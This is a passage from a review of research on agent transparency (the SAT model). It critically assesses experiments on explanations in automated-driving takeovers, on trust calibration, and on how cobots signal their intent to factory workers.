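Drivers responded about 0.9 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident (*p* = 0.02). In the gain version, the estimated time fell from about 2.5 seconds to 1.7. The gain and loss phrases are both crude forecasts, and using one instead of the other had no significant effect on takeover time. The words about the accident therefore seem to have saved more time than they took to understand.

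The comparison may not be fair, however. An experimenter secretly pressed the brake to imitate an automatic safety system, and Zhang and colleagues describe this braking only for the trips on which the message left out the accident. If it happened only on those trips, drivers may have responded later because the car was already slowing down. The researchers also analyzed the 124 trips as if each came from a different person. The road was otherwise empty and the drivers had nothing else to do, so the experiment is weak evidence about drivers who have to look up from a phone.

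Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, split 54 drivers into six groups and gave them a number-search task to keep them occupied. The display, based on the SAT model, used a light that went from green to yellow to red as the car became less certain. Three of the groups also saw a short written reason when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". In the most difficult scenes, a takeover alert followed that left drivers only three seconds.

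Drivers who saw the reasons took over significantly faster (*p* = 0.007), and some anticipated the alert and took over before it. Judging by the F statistic, the reasons accounted for about 9% of the variation in takeover time. The reason could appear while the car was still driving itself, so drivers had time to read it before they had to act. In the Virginia Tech experiments, the robot gave its reasons with the request or afterwards. Huang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that an early explanation helps, but it doesn't show that adding a reason to the request would.

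*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes the dataset from a larger, more recent simulator experiment, which compared a basic display with an explanatory one among 64 drivers. The explanations did not significantly reduce takeover time in either planned or unplanned takeovers.

Information about the car's view of the road may instead help drivers decide when to leave the automation on. In *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), an experiment set in complex city traffic, drivers switched off the automation less often when the car shared its situation awareness with them. Sharing it did not delay their response to takeover requests. Switching off the automation less often is an improvement only if it was working well, since a driver who leaves a failing system on is relying on it too much.

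More information can also slow drivers down. In a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) tested three versions of a voice assistant with 39 drivers. The versions differed only during manual driving, when the assistant warned of hazards eight seconds ahead. The warnings supported comprehension ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), projection ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet") or both. These are Endsley's levels of situation awareness applied to the road, whereas SAT levels would describe the car's reasoning and forecasts.

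Drivers began to steer after 6.15 seconds when they heard both comprehension and projection information, 4.89 seconds with comprehension alone and 4.67 seconds with projection alone. Only the difference between hearing both and hearing projection alone was statistically significant. The printed *p*-value for the overall effect is 0.006, but the F statistic implies about 0.017, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

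Wang suggested that the additional information prolonged drivers' decisions. A simpler explanation is that the combined message took longer to say, and timing started when the assistant began to speak. Wang doubted this because braking times did not differ significantly, but the averages followed the same order, from 5.18 seconds with both pieces of information to 4.39 seconds with projection alone. Drivers took over equally fast with all three assistants, as expected, because the assistants gave the same information while the car was driving itself.

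Together, the experiments support giving the driver a short reason before they have to act, especially when the hazard is hard to see. They do not show that a longer takeover request produces a faster takeover.

### Control after the takeover

There is less evidence on takeover quality, and the measures often disagree. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw the car's reasons kept a longer minimum time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes course. This is the best evidence that an explanation can make a takeover safer. But these drivers also varied more in lane position, which Huang and colleagues interpreted as less stable driving, perhaps caused by extra mental load.

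That interpretation is uncertain because at least one of the takeovers required the driver to steer around a stopped vehicle. A driver who moves over early and leaves plenty of room will also vary more in position. In one of her dissertation experiments, Wang analysed roadworks separately from other takeovers because they required a lane change. Unless takeovers are separated in a similar way, more variation could mean either poor control or good avoidance of an obstacle.

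Taylor and colleagues found that giving drivers all the robot's information at once may have a drawback when some of it is wrong. After taking over, drivers with the inaccurate robot reached a top speed of about 90 km/h when it gave everything at once, compared with 85 km/h when they had to ask. Taylor and colleagues thought the explanations had made drivers too confident. Given the order of the drives, people may instead have slowed down on the second because the robot had already misled them on the first. Average speed, minimum speed and steering did not differ significantly.

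The robots themselves may have affected the driving. In an earlier experiment in her dissertation, Wang had 24 people drive with a robot and with a voice alone, each in an informative and a conversational style. The takeover requests used the same words throughout, and takeover times were almost identical, at 1.40 to 1.46 seconds. But with the robot, drivers looked away from the road more often and reached higher sideways acceleration after taking over at roadworks. Every driver in the all-at-once and on-request experiments had a robot, so the results may not apply to a plain voice or a dashboard display.

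When the car used conversational speech, it moved sideways more gently after drivers took over in fog, at a tunnel and when a pedestrian stepped into the road. However, drivers had lower situation awareness than with the informative style. Better control therefore did not accompany better awareness in this experiment, although the SAT model is meant to improve decisions by improving awareness.

### What drivers like and trust

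Most drivers in both experiments preferred to hear the explanation without asking. The all-at-once robot was the choice of 84% in the 2022 experiment, where some said that asking took too much time, and 60% in the 2023 experiment. The drivers who disagreed found the extra information distracting or unnecessary, especially when they could already see the hazard. As a group, though, the 30 drivers in the 2023 experiment rated the on-request robot as faster to respond and said it was easier to understand how to use it, but they also reported more effort with it.

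The same preference for information appeared in Wang's test of the three voice assistants. Of the 39 drivers, 21 ranked the assistant that gave both comprehension and projection as their first choice, and only four chose the one that gave projection alone. Yet drivers steered later with the combined assistant than with the projection-only one. A carmaker that chose among these designs by asking customers would probably pick the one with the slowest steering response.

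Drivers in Huang and colleagues' study took over faster when the car gave written reasons, but they rated it as less useful and less acceptable. The coloured lights had already warned them that the car was uncertain, so the text may have seemed redundant.

Zhang and colleagues found that messages about a loss irritated drivers more than messages about a gain, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Drivers also rated the loss messages as less convincing and less sensible. Since the loss messages did not produce significantly faster takeovers, designers have no reason to prefer them in this setting.

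Trust changed less than preference did. Written reasons did not significantly affect trust in Huang and colleagues' experiment, nor did the method of delivery in the two robot experiments. In Wang's comparison, however, drivers trusted the robot more than the voice alone, even though both gave the same accurate information. Calibrated trust should match the car's reliability, so a rise in trust that comes from adding a robot to the voice does not show that the explanation is better.

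### When the explanation is wrong

In the Virginia Tech experiments, "low reliability" meant that some of the robot's statements were false, not that the car drove worse. The effect of these false statements on takeovers is still unclear. Taylor and colleagues found slower takeovers with the inaccurate robot, probably because drivers had to check the road against what they had heard. Zang and Jeon found no significant effect on takeover time, but drivers noticed less of what was on the road and reported more effort.

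The second experiment in Zang's thesis had the opposite result. Its 53 participants each drove with both an accurate and an inaccurate agent, and they took longer to take over with the accurate one. Drivers might listen to the end when they believe the agent, and turn to the road sooner when they doubt it. But doubt can also make a driver hesitate, as Taylor and colleagues suggested. Takeover time alone doesn't show which response is better, because a driver may take longer in order to check the road carefully.

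Taylor's drivers noticed the errors, rating the accurate robot at 5.73 out of 7 for accuracy and the inaccurate one at 4.87, but their trust scores did not differ significantly. Another experiment from the laboratory, *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), did link accurate information to greater affective trust (trust based on feeling).

A much larger experiment, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), found that errors in a car's explanations strongly affected people's opinions of it. In the study, 232 people judged simulated rides as passengers. The driving was identical, but the explanations contained no errors, less serious errors or more serious errors. Average comfort in relying on the car was 4.59 with no errors, 3.48 with less serious errors and 2.71 with more serious ones, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction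 in Complex Systems* (2025). Willingness to rely on the car, a yes-or-no choice rescaled to 1–10, fell from 3.65 to 2.43 and then 1.60.

The passengers also rated the car's driving as worse when its explanations were wrong. This is reasonable if the error comes from the system that steers, since a car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian may brake for it. But if a separate program writes the explanations and the driving system detected everything correctly, a bad explanation could lead people to stop using a good car. The passengers did not have to take over, so the experiment doesn't show how wrong explanations affect a driver's response in an emergency, only how they affect willingness to rely on the car.

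Giving reasons may also be worthwhile only when the information is accurate. Zang's second experiment varied both the amount of information and its accuracy. The middle amount, which gave the car's actions and the reasons for them, came with higher trust, lower workload and better situation awareness only when the agent was reliable.

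## Does a driver need the car's reasons, or only its action and forecast?

Most experiments with the SAT model add the levels in order, so they cannot test the 2014 suggestion that a person in a hurry might need only Levels 1 and 3 (the action and the forecast). A proper test would compare a display of those two levels with one that adds Level 2 (the reasons), using people who have little time to read either. It would also have to measure more than whether trust goes up, since a display can raise trust just as easily when the car drives badly.

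### A truck in the lane

Li, Liu and colleagues ran what they present as the first such test in a car, at Tongji University in Shanghai (*The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, 2024). The simulated car was highly automated, so the people inside never had to help it or watch the road. The analysis covered 36 licensed drivers, 12 for each of three displays, and each person took two drives.

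At the start of a drive, the participant watched digits on a screen to the right of the steering wheel and pressed a key whenever a digit matched the one before it. After about 65 seconds, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a truck standing across the road. A beep sounded, and a bird's-eye animation of the event replaced the digits. Li and colleagues based the scene on a real crash, in which a car with driver assistance stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck. The simulated car instead changed lanes and drove past the truck, unless the participant took over first.

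The truck was 130 metres away on one drive and 260 metres away on the other. At 78 km/h a car covers 78 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 21.7 metres per second, so participants had

130 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 6 seconds, or 260 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 12 seconds.

One group's animation showed only the car's current action (Level 1). The second group's also showed a projection of the event (Levels 1 and 3), and the third group's added the reason for the action (all three levels). After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car on six items and their workload in terms of time pressure, mental effort and stress.

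| Measure | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 3 | All three levels | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (average rank) | 18.71 | 45.21 | 45.58 | Significant |
| Accuracy on the number task (average rank) | 58.63 | 80.25 | 78.63 | Significant |
| Workload (average score) | 84.12 | 78.22 | 100.64 | Not significant (*p* = 0.074) |
| Unrequested takeovers in 24 drives | 4 | 2 | 2 | Not significant |

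Li and colleagues calculated the average ranks by ordering all the scores from lowest to highest and averaging each group's positions. The difference in trust was large. The Level 1 group's average rank would have been 12.5 if all its ratings had been lower than those of the other groups. The ranks imply that a rating from either of the other groups would be higher than one from the Level 1 group about 87% of the time.

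People with the two fuller displays also looked at the central screen more and at the road less. Display type accounted for about 9% of the variation in where people looked.

Participants took control from the car eight times, although it needed no help. Three of these takeovers occurred in the Level 1 group with the truck 130 metres away, and one occurred in each of the other five combinations of display and distance. Li and colleagues consider these takeovers the clearest sign that someone did not rely on the car, but eight are too few to compare the displays.

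### Did the reasons really add nothing?

Showing levels 1 and 3 produced almost exactly the same trust as showing all three levels, which fits the 2014 suggestion. But the experiment was a weak test of whether the reasons matter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two fuller displays looked much alike because the event was so simple. Several participants said they had ignored the details on the screen and watched the road. One had looked at the road first, and by then it was too late to study the display.

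The participants probably felt little time pressure either. The distance to the truck had no significant effect on any measure, and some people said the two drives felt much the same. But in the larger study of simulated rides in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, people were less willing to rely on the car when the potential harm seemed greater and more willing when the driving looked difficult. Chen and colleagues also had in mind an operator who must judge a proposal before time runs out, whereas the passengers in the Tongji car would be safe even if they did nothing.

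Showing the car's reasons may have increased workload. The average workload score was 22 points higher with all three levels than with Levels 1 and 3, and one participant complained that the full display looked messy. But with 12 people per display, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation, so it cannot establish that reasons add to workload or that they add nothing to trust.

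The printed ranks also reveal a statistical error. The test that Li and colleagues used assumes that every score is independent, but they included two ratings from each of the 36 people, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The average rank of *N* scores is (*N* + 1) ÷ 2, and the three trust ranks average 36.5, so *N* is 72, or two ratings per person.

The trust result would remain significant after a correction for repeated ratings. Even if everyone had given identical ratings on both drives, making the second rating redundant, the test statistic would fall only from 26.1 to about 13, still above the 6.0 needed for significance. The result for the number task is less secure. Its ranks imply 144 records, four per person, and under the same worst-case assumption the statistic would fall from 8.5 to about 2. Neither this result nor the difference in gaze would then be significant.

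The researchers recorded gaze before and after the animation on each drive, and the results give another reason to doubt that the displays changed where people looked. If the animation had an effect, the groups should have differed more afterwards, but the researchers found no significant change from before to after in any group. On the second drive, people had already seen the animation once, which could hide an effect. The groups may also have differed from the start.

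The experiment did not include a display with only Levels 1 and 2, so we cannot tell whether the forecast itself raised trust or whether any addition to a bare display would have done the same.

### When the driver cannot see the cause

Once the vehicle in front had moved, anyone who looked up could see the truck and understand why the car was changing lanes. RoboLeader's reasons also had little effect when participants had other information about the route. Reasons may be more useful when people cannot see the cause for themselves.

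The takeover experiment by Huang and colleagues is relevant here, although they did not design it to compare these levels. In one scene, the alert came in dense fog, with a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead. All the drivers saw the coloured light, which is Level 3 information because it showed the car's uncertainty. Those who also saw a written reason took over sooner, and the reason did not significantly raise their workload or change the share of time they spent looking at the road.

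This counts against leaving out the reasons, at least when fog hides the hazard. But the light showed only uncertainty, not a projected outcome, and drivers could read the reason before the alert. The statistics also treat 84 takeovers by 54 drivers as independent. Correcting this would weaken the result for takeover time but probably not remove it.

Reasons also did well in an online experiment about cars that behave in puzzling ways. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 licensed US drivers six short videos of simulated rides. In one, the car stopped abruptly, and seconds later a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus. In another, the car stopped some distance before a green light because an emergency vehicle was approaching.

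The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven groups of about 49. One group received no explanations. The other six received short, medium or long explanations, either as text alone or as text with a synthetic voice. For the pedestrian, the short version was "Running pedestrian detected", which supports perception. The medium version added that the pedestrian intended to cross, which supports comprehension. The long version also included a projection, "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

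Each video paused partway through for three questions about what was on the road, what it meant and what might happen next. Participants then watched the rest of the video and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. After all six videos, they rated their workload.

Trust was significantly higher with the middle version than with no explanation (*p* = 0.011), the shortest version (*p* = 0.036) or the longest (*p* = 0.047). The effect was small, since the amount of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. Adding a voice made no significant difference. Workload was also highest with the middle version, perhaps because people were working to interpret what they read.

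Any explanation helped people answer the questions correctly, and explanations accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Scores did not differ significantly among the three amounts of explanation, so the extra trust that came with the middle version had no matching gain in measured awareness.

Adding a forecast lowered trust in this experiment and raised it in the Tongji one. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people could already infer the danger from the pedestrian's intention, which made the percentage redundant. The wording may also have affected trust. In the framework behind the explanations, a projection describes what would happen if the car did not act, but a passenger could easily read "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" as a prediction of what the car was going to do. People had to work out what the number meant for their decision, as they did with RoboLeader's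 time stamp.

The experiment does not test Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2 either, because every projection came with the comprehension message. Participants also did not have to act. The levels differ from the SAT model's because they follow Endsley's account of what a person knows about the road. The message "Running pedestrian detected" describes something the car has perceived, and the car's own action appears only in the video.

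Avetisyan and colleagues cite a 2015 simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues that separated actions from reasons. The car announced its action, the reason, or both, then braked suddenly to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard only the action drove worst, because they tried to take back control without knowing why the car was braking. Those who heard both drove most safely but had the highest workload. The experiment shows the danger of announcing an unexpected action on its own, but it included no forecasts, and it is still unknown whether a forecast could have replaced the reason.

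### What designers put in Level 3

Two other studies of driving displays cite the SAT model and report benefits from showing all three levels, but their results depend heavily on what the researchers called Level 3.

In *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, Xie and Yuan (2024) tested 20 drivers in a conditionally automated car approaching roadworks on a motorway. When the car was less than six seconds from a collision, a voice told the driver to take over immediately. The dashboard showed basic information about the car, traffic and route, then the same information plus an explanation of the car's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard, and finally all of this plus "behavior prediction".

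| Measure | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful takeovers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Drivers who braked | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Reaction time | 5.02 s | 4.48 s | 4.21 s |

With 20 drivers, the step from 80% to 90% is only two people, and Xie and Yuan give no significance tests. The drivers used the displays in turn, apparently from the plainest to the fullest, so practice at the same task could account for some or all of the improvement.

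"Behavior prediction" is also a misleading name for what drivers saw during the takeover, which was a recommended action. Before the takeover, they saw a forecast of whether the car would soon need help. Good advice can improve a takeover without telling the driver what will happen next, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts.

The recommendations mainly helped the 10 drivers with less than five years' experience. Xie and Yuan concluded that experienced drivers need only the first two levels. This differs from the 2014 proposal for showing drivers less information, because it keeps the reasons and drops Level 3.

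In *Find My Friend*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) followed the SAT model more closely. They turned its three levels into seven design principles and built displays for a car that helps its driver find a friend on a city street. The driver gives the car a photograph, and the driver and car both search the pavement as they travel at 40 km/h. In one experiment, the driver spotted the friend first and either took over or told the car where to stop. In the other, the car spotted the friend first and either asked for the driver's approval or drove to the friend without asking.

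The plainest display showed that the car was scanning people and announced when it had found the friend. The next marked each pedestrian as a match or not and added the friend's photo and the direction of any danger. The fullest added the degree of similarity as a percentage and the expected parking place and time. These additions count as Level 3 under the original definitions, since they express uncertainty and predict an outcome. The match marks fit Level 2 less well because they show what the car concluded about each person but not the reason, such as a coat or hairstyle.

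Trust differed significantly between the displays in both experiments and was highest with the display that showed the most information. Several kinds of workload, including visual demand, fell as the displays showed more, although Chen and colleagues had expected more information to take more effort. One participant said the percentages made it possible to check people the car had rated as similar but rejected, so this Level 3 information can help someone catch a possible mistake.

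The reporting calls for some caution because Zhang, You and colleagues list 28 participants for the first experiment, but their main statistics imply 31. Neither experiment put people under serious time pressure, and the scenarios the researchers describe include no false match. The displays were cumulative, so nobody saw the percentages and arrival times without the match marks.

The four sets of displays compare as follows.

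| Study | Level 2 content | Level 3 content | Did anyone see Level 3 without Level 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reason for the lane change | Projection of the event | Yes |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | What the pedestrian intends | Risk of a collision | No |
| Xie and Yuan | Car's behaviour and the hazard ahead | Recommended action during the takeover | No |
| Zhang, You and colleagues | Match marks, photo, direction of danger | Similarity percentage, parking place and time | No |

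Only the Tongji experiment compares the combinations of information needed to answer this question, and it does so in a situation where reasons were least likely to help. For now, it is plausible that a hurried driver can do without reasons when the hazard is visible, but there is little evidence for this when the hazard is hidden.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

Li and colleagues concluded that showing the action and the projection may improve trust calibration without adding workload. Their results show that trust rose, but not that it became better calibrated. The researchers told participants in advance that the car was very reliable, and it could handle the truck on every drive, so the study could not distinguish better calibration from a general rise in trust. An animation that showed a smooth lane change regardless of the car's real plans might have raised trust just as much.

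Testing whether people's trust is calibrated requires a system that is sometimes untrustworthy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers vary the system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. Under the paper's definition, trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes that trust.

Suppose the Tongji car had failed to change lanes on half the drives, as the car in the real crash did. If the display merely raised trust, drivers would take over less often, even on drives heading for a collision. If it calibrated trust, they would take over less often when the car was about to avoid the truck and more often when it was not. The experiments with unreliable in-car robots did not test this either, because only the robots' statements were unreliable.

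In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), each driver used both a more reliable and a less reliable automated system in a simulator while doing other tasks. Some drivers also saw a symbol that conveyed the system's uncertainty. When the automation failed, those drivers had a longer time to collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility and trusted it more. Higher trust was compatible with safer behaviour here, but the evidence that the display was useful is how drivers behaved during failures.

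Trust can also rise when it is not warranted. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulated car with partial automation, which requires the driver to watch the road. On each drive the car failed six times without warning, for example by not detecting a pedestrian. One group had no special display. The others saw boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path for the next few seconds, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard could be missing, or the green line could run straight into the hazard.

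Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than drivers with no display, although the car failed in the same six places for everyone. Trust was about 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with both the path and the boxes. Ratings in the experiment ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but drivers who saw them rated their own awareness higher.

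Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the failures analysed, and the displays had no significant direct effect on success. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link through drivers' awareness, which was higher with the displays and higher when takeovers succeeded. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome, so success may have raised the ratings.

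The extra trust therefore did no measurable harm in this experiment, although with 12 drivers per display it could have missed a moderate effect. Drivers may partly have been rating how much they liked seeing the car's plans. The planned path is Level 1 information under the 2014 definitions, even though Wang and colleagues connect it with projection. It seems that showing a failing car's planned path can be enough to raise trust in the car, even when that path leads to a collision.

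For these reasons, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats favourable ratings as weaker evidence than behaviour, such as which tasks people hand over, how closely they monitor the car and how they respond to its limits. Even behaviour has to be judged against what the car can do. Participants in the Tongji experiment spent about 80% of their viewing time on the central screen, and those with the fuller displays spent more. This is harmless in a highly automated car. In a conditionally automated car, a driver who looks at the road less may need longer to understand a takeover request. With partial automation there may be no request, and a driver who has looked away because the display was reassuring could miss the truck that the car also failed to detect.

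## How is the model used for factory robots?

In factories, the SAT model has so far served mainly as a vocabulary for designers. Researchers have used its levels to classify the signals that a cobot, a robot built to work beside people without a fence, might give its human co-worker. Engineers have also built and tested robots that show some of the same information, but they mostly based their designs on other ideas.

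### Working beside a cobot

A military operator sits at a screen and a person in an automated car has at least a dashboard, but a worker beside a cobot may be looking at a part while holding it in place with both hands. The worker can easily miss text on a monitor, and machinery can drown out speech. The signals that suit this work are often brief, such as a flash, a beep or a buzz on the wrist.

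The worker also shares the robot's space, so misunderstanding the robot may lead them to reach into its arm's path, whereas the operator of a distant vehicle may accept a bad route. The worker often most needs to know where the arm will be in the next second. The robot's reasons become useful when the worker has to decide whether to correct its plan.

### Sorting signals by level, time span and sense

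In *Designing Intent*, Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues (2025) proposed classifying these signals along three dimensions. The first is the SAT level, which they describe as perception, reasoning or projection. The second is task abstraction, meaning the breadth and time span a message covers. Operational messages concern an immediate action such as moving an arm, tactical messages a short-term plan such as the order of assembly steps, and strategic messages long-term aims such as an efficient workflow. The third is modality, the sense that receives the signal (sight, hearing or touch).

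The three dimensions have three options each, which gives 27 kinds of signal, not counting signals that combine senses. Chiossi and colleagues hope to develop a shared toolkit of tested signals that designers can reuse in different workplaces.

The main example is a robot that helps a worker with drilling and fastening. A light on the robot flashes just before the drill moves into position. This signal is classified as Level 1, operational and visual. The worker wears a device that vibrates when the robot is ready for the two to move together, which is classified as Level 2, tactical and haptic (felt by touch). A voice announces "I will now assemble the left panel", which is classified as Level 3, strategic and auditory.

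Designers can use the modality dimension to notice when every warning on a machine depends on the worker looking at it. Chiossi and colleagues also point out combinations that designers rarely try, such as using vibrations to convey long-term plans. But theirs is a position paper, and they did not test any of the signals on workers.

### Do the signals fit their levels?

The flashing light and the spoken plan fit Level 1, which in the 2014 report includes an agent's proposed actions. The spoken plan, "I will now assemble the left panel," describes the robot's next task without predicting the result.

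Some adaptations of the model for cars also moved planned manoeuvres to Level 3. In the drilling example, the change puts the same kind of information at two levels, because the light and the voice both announce what the robot is about to do. They differ mainly in how far ahead the announced actions are, which the abstraction dimension already records.

The vibration is harder to defend as Level 2 because it signals the robot's current state, "ready", without giving a reason for it. Chiossi and colleagues use a beep to signal a change of task and also place it at Level 2, which raises the same problem. To convey a reason by touch, a designer would have to teach workers a code, such as two short buzzes for a misaligned hole.

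The examples also omit most of the 27 combinations. Every immediate signal is at Level 1, every short-term signal at Level 2 and every long-term signal at Level 3, so the examples do not show that the SAT level and the time span are separate choices. The definitions contribute to this overlap, because Chiossi and colleagues say that strategic messages explain why the system is acting, which is also the purpose of Level 2.

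The 2014 definitions separate the two dimensions more clearly. The invented messages below show what a cobot could convey at each level over each time span.

| Time span | Level 1: action or goal | Level 2: reason | Level 3: outcome or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | "Drilling now." | "Slowing down because your hand is close." | "The drill may slip." |
| Tactical | "Left panel next." | "The right panel has not arrived." | "Left panel finished in two minutes." |
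| Strategic | "Ten units to build today." | "Two customers need early delivery." | "The last unit may be an hour late." |

As with cars, the shift probably comes from Endsley's theory. Chiossi and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Endsley for the SAT framework and do not cite the Army report.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025), published later that year by several of the same researchers, makes this basis explicit. It keeps the three dimensions but takes its "transparency levels" directly from Endsley. Level 1 covers current states such as sensor readings, Level 2 covers goals, constraints and decision logic, and Level 3 covers planned actions and predicted outcomes. Goals are one level higher than in the Army report, and plans are two levels higher.

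The drilling vibration stays at Level 2 in this version. Li and colleagues explain that it conveys the robot's comprehension of the shared task and its timing. But the worker who feels it learns only that the robot is ready, not how the robot worked that out.

The new levels also make the advice on timing inconsistent. Li and colleagues recommend brief Level 1 cues when time is short and say that Level 3 messages can wait for a lull in the work. A forecast of when a panel will be finished can wait, but a warning about a planned swing of the arm, which is also Level 3 under their definitions, cannot. Elsewhere they say that Level 1 cues typically have to arrive within milliseconds of an impending action, which treats the coming movement as Level 1. Two designers following different parts of this advice could therefore disagree on whether to send the same warning immediately or hold it for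 a lull.

Li and colleagues say that their recommendations draw partly on several pilot deployments, but they report no participants or measurements from them.

### A robot that shows its planned cuts

A meat-cutting robot built at Virginia Tech displays some of this information to the worker. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial robot arm with an electric carving knife that slices pork loins and trims the fat from the chops. A camera photographs the meat, and a program separates meat from fat by colour and plans the knife's path. Before the robot moves, a screen shows the photograph with the planned cut drawn on it, and the worker can approve the cut, reject it, or drag points along the path to correct it.

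Parekh and colleagues describe transparency as communicating intentions, uncertainties and unexpected events. They do not organise their displays by SAT level, but the content is similar. The planned cut is Level 1 information, and the detected boundary between meat and fat comes close to Level 2, because the trimming path follows that boundary. If a shadow causes a detection error, the worker may be able to see both that the cut is wrong and why.

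Like the military planner, this robot makes a proposal and waits for an answer. It can do this because its program stores the whole path before the knife moves. A robot that runs on a learned policy may not store the whole path in advance.

The robot estimates its uncertainty after each cut. The camera cannot see bones inside the meat, but a knife that hits one tends to drag the meat along. The program therefore draws a box around the meat in photographs taken before and after the cut, and calculates *d*, the average distance that the four corners have moved. It converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1:

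Ψ(*d*) = (*e*^(*βd*) − *e*^(−*βd*)) ÷ (*e*^(*βd*) + *e*^(−*βd*)) = tanh(*βd*)

The designers choose *β*, and a larger value makes small movements raise the score more. In tests, the score was 12% when the meat had moved 1.1 cm, 46% at 2.9 cm and 93% at 4.5 cm. It also rose with rotation, from 23% at 10 degrees to 93% at 39 degrees.

These percentages are a rescaled measure of movement, though a worker could easily misread them as the chance that the cut failed. The designers could raise all of them by choosing a larger *β*, without any new evidence about the meat. Parekh and colleagues planned the test cuts to run into bone, so the results do not show how often a good cut would trigger a false alarm.

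The worker can use the score to decide whether to inspect the last cut, whereas a Level 3 forecast would give a warning before the next one. Chen and colleagues included an agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, so the score fits the model even though it is not a prediction.

A coloured light attracts the worker's attention from a distance, which suits a noisy plant where one person may supply meat to several robots. The light is green in normal operation and yellow when a hand comes near. It turns red if a hand enters the robot's working area, if the knife hits something hard or if the uncertainty score is too high. Each cause calls for a different response, so a worker who sees red still has to find out whether to pull back, check the knife or inspect the meat.

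The robot can stop itself to prevent an accident, without relying on the worker. An overhead camera detected a hand in the working area in 47 of 50 trials and stopped the arm almost at once. The knife's force sensor detected all 20 contacts with artificial bone, but the robot took an average of 2.1 seconds to stop, and more than four seconds in three trials.

Parekh and colleagues demonstrated the system to 10 experts in meat processing and 10 in robotics. Seventeen of the 20 preferred the automatic stop to the usual emergency button. The experts rated the robot as safer, more useful and less in need of monitoring when it showed its plan and uncertainty than when it cut without showing them. But when they ranked those two versions against each other, the average ranks were similar.

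This is weak support for the planning display. The significance tests covered all four demonstrations together, including the two about stopping the robot, so they do not isolate the display's effect. The researchers also did not measure whether the display helped anyone catch a bad cut, which is the test that matters for calibrated trust.

### An arrow towards a robot out of sight

Workers who walk between stations often have the robot behind them. Sahin, Subramanian and Sahin tested a display for this situation in *Using Augmented Reality to Enhance Worker Situational Awareness In Human Robot Interaction* (2024). Their 10 participants worked at the stations of a mock assembly line, facing away from the robot. They wore earbuds that reduced sound by 26 decibels, because factory workers often can't hear a robot move over the noise of the machinery.

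Each participant completed six trials in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. In three of them, the headset showed an arrow pointing towards the robot's tool. At random moments, a red box signalled the participant to stop and use a tablet to answer SAGAT questions about where the tool was and which way it was moving.

Nine of the 10 people located the tool more accurately with the arrow, and nine better judged its direction. All 10 felt more confident.

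| Measure | *t* | Printed *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Error in locating the tool | −3.59 | 0.002 |
| Correct answers about its direction | 2.42 | 0.026 |
| Confidence | 4.02 | 0.008 |
| Time taken to answer | −1.78 | 0.091 |

The *p*-value for confidence is probably a misprint for 0.0008, since it should be smaller than the first *p*-value. The other values match a test for two separate groups of 10, although the same people used both displays. Neither problem casts much doubt on the arrow's benefit. A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared the arrow only with an empty display, in a task where people could neither see nor hear the robot. It shows that the arrow is better than no information, but not that it is better than a mirror or a light on the wall. The experiment also did not test whether people stayed out of the robot's way.

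Sahin and colleagues based the experiment on Endsley's theory, not the SAT model, but their results help show why Endsley's levels and the SAT levels should stay separate. The arrow shows only where the tool is now, which is Level 1 information in the SAT model. It still improved answers to the question about movement, presumably because people had seen the arrow turn, and the researchers classified that question as projection. A display can therefore help someone project without containing a forecast. If designers assigned every message that helps a worker anticipate something to SAT Level 3, this arrow would belong there too.

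In *User-centered design in mobile human-robot cooperation*, Colceriu, Theis and colleagues (2023) also started from situation awareness. They designed a touchscreen for a mobile cobot that fetches motors and places them in a table frame while a worker greases and screws in parts. One view shows the finished assembly, another shows the robot's current task and progress, and a third is a checklist. Most of this would count as Level 1 information, and the display doesn't show the reasons for the robot's choices.

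Thirty assembly workers tried a mock-up of the display and answered 20 questions about a simulated job. They answered 93% of the questions about the task correctly and 87% of those about the robot. The researchers also report a "situation awareness" score of 0.83, but they calculated it from the workers' ratings of how helpful the information was. Workers could see the display while they answered, and the study didn't compare it with another display. The results suggest that workers could find what they needed on the screen, but cannot show that the display improved their awareness.

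### The missing comparison

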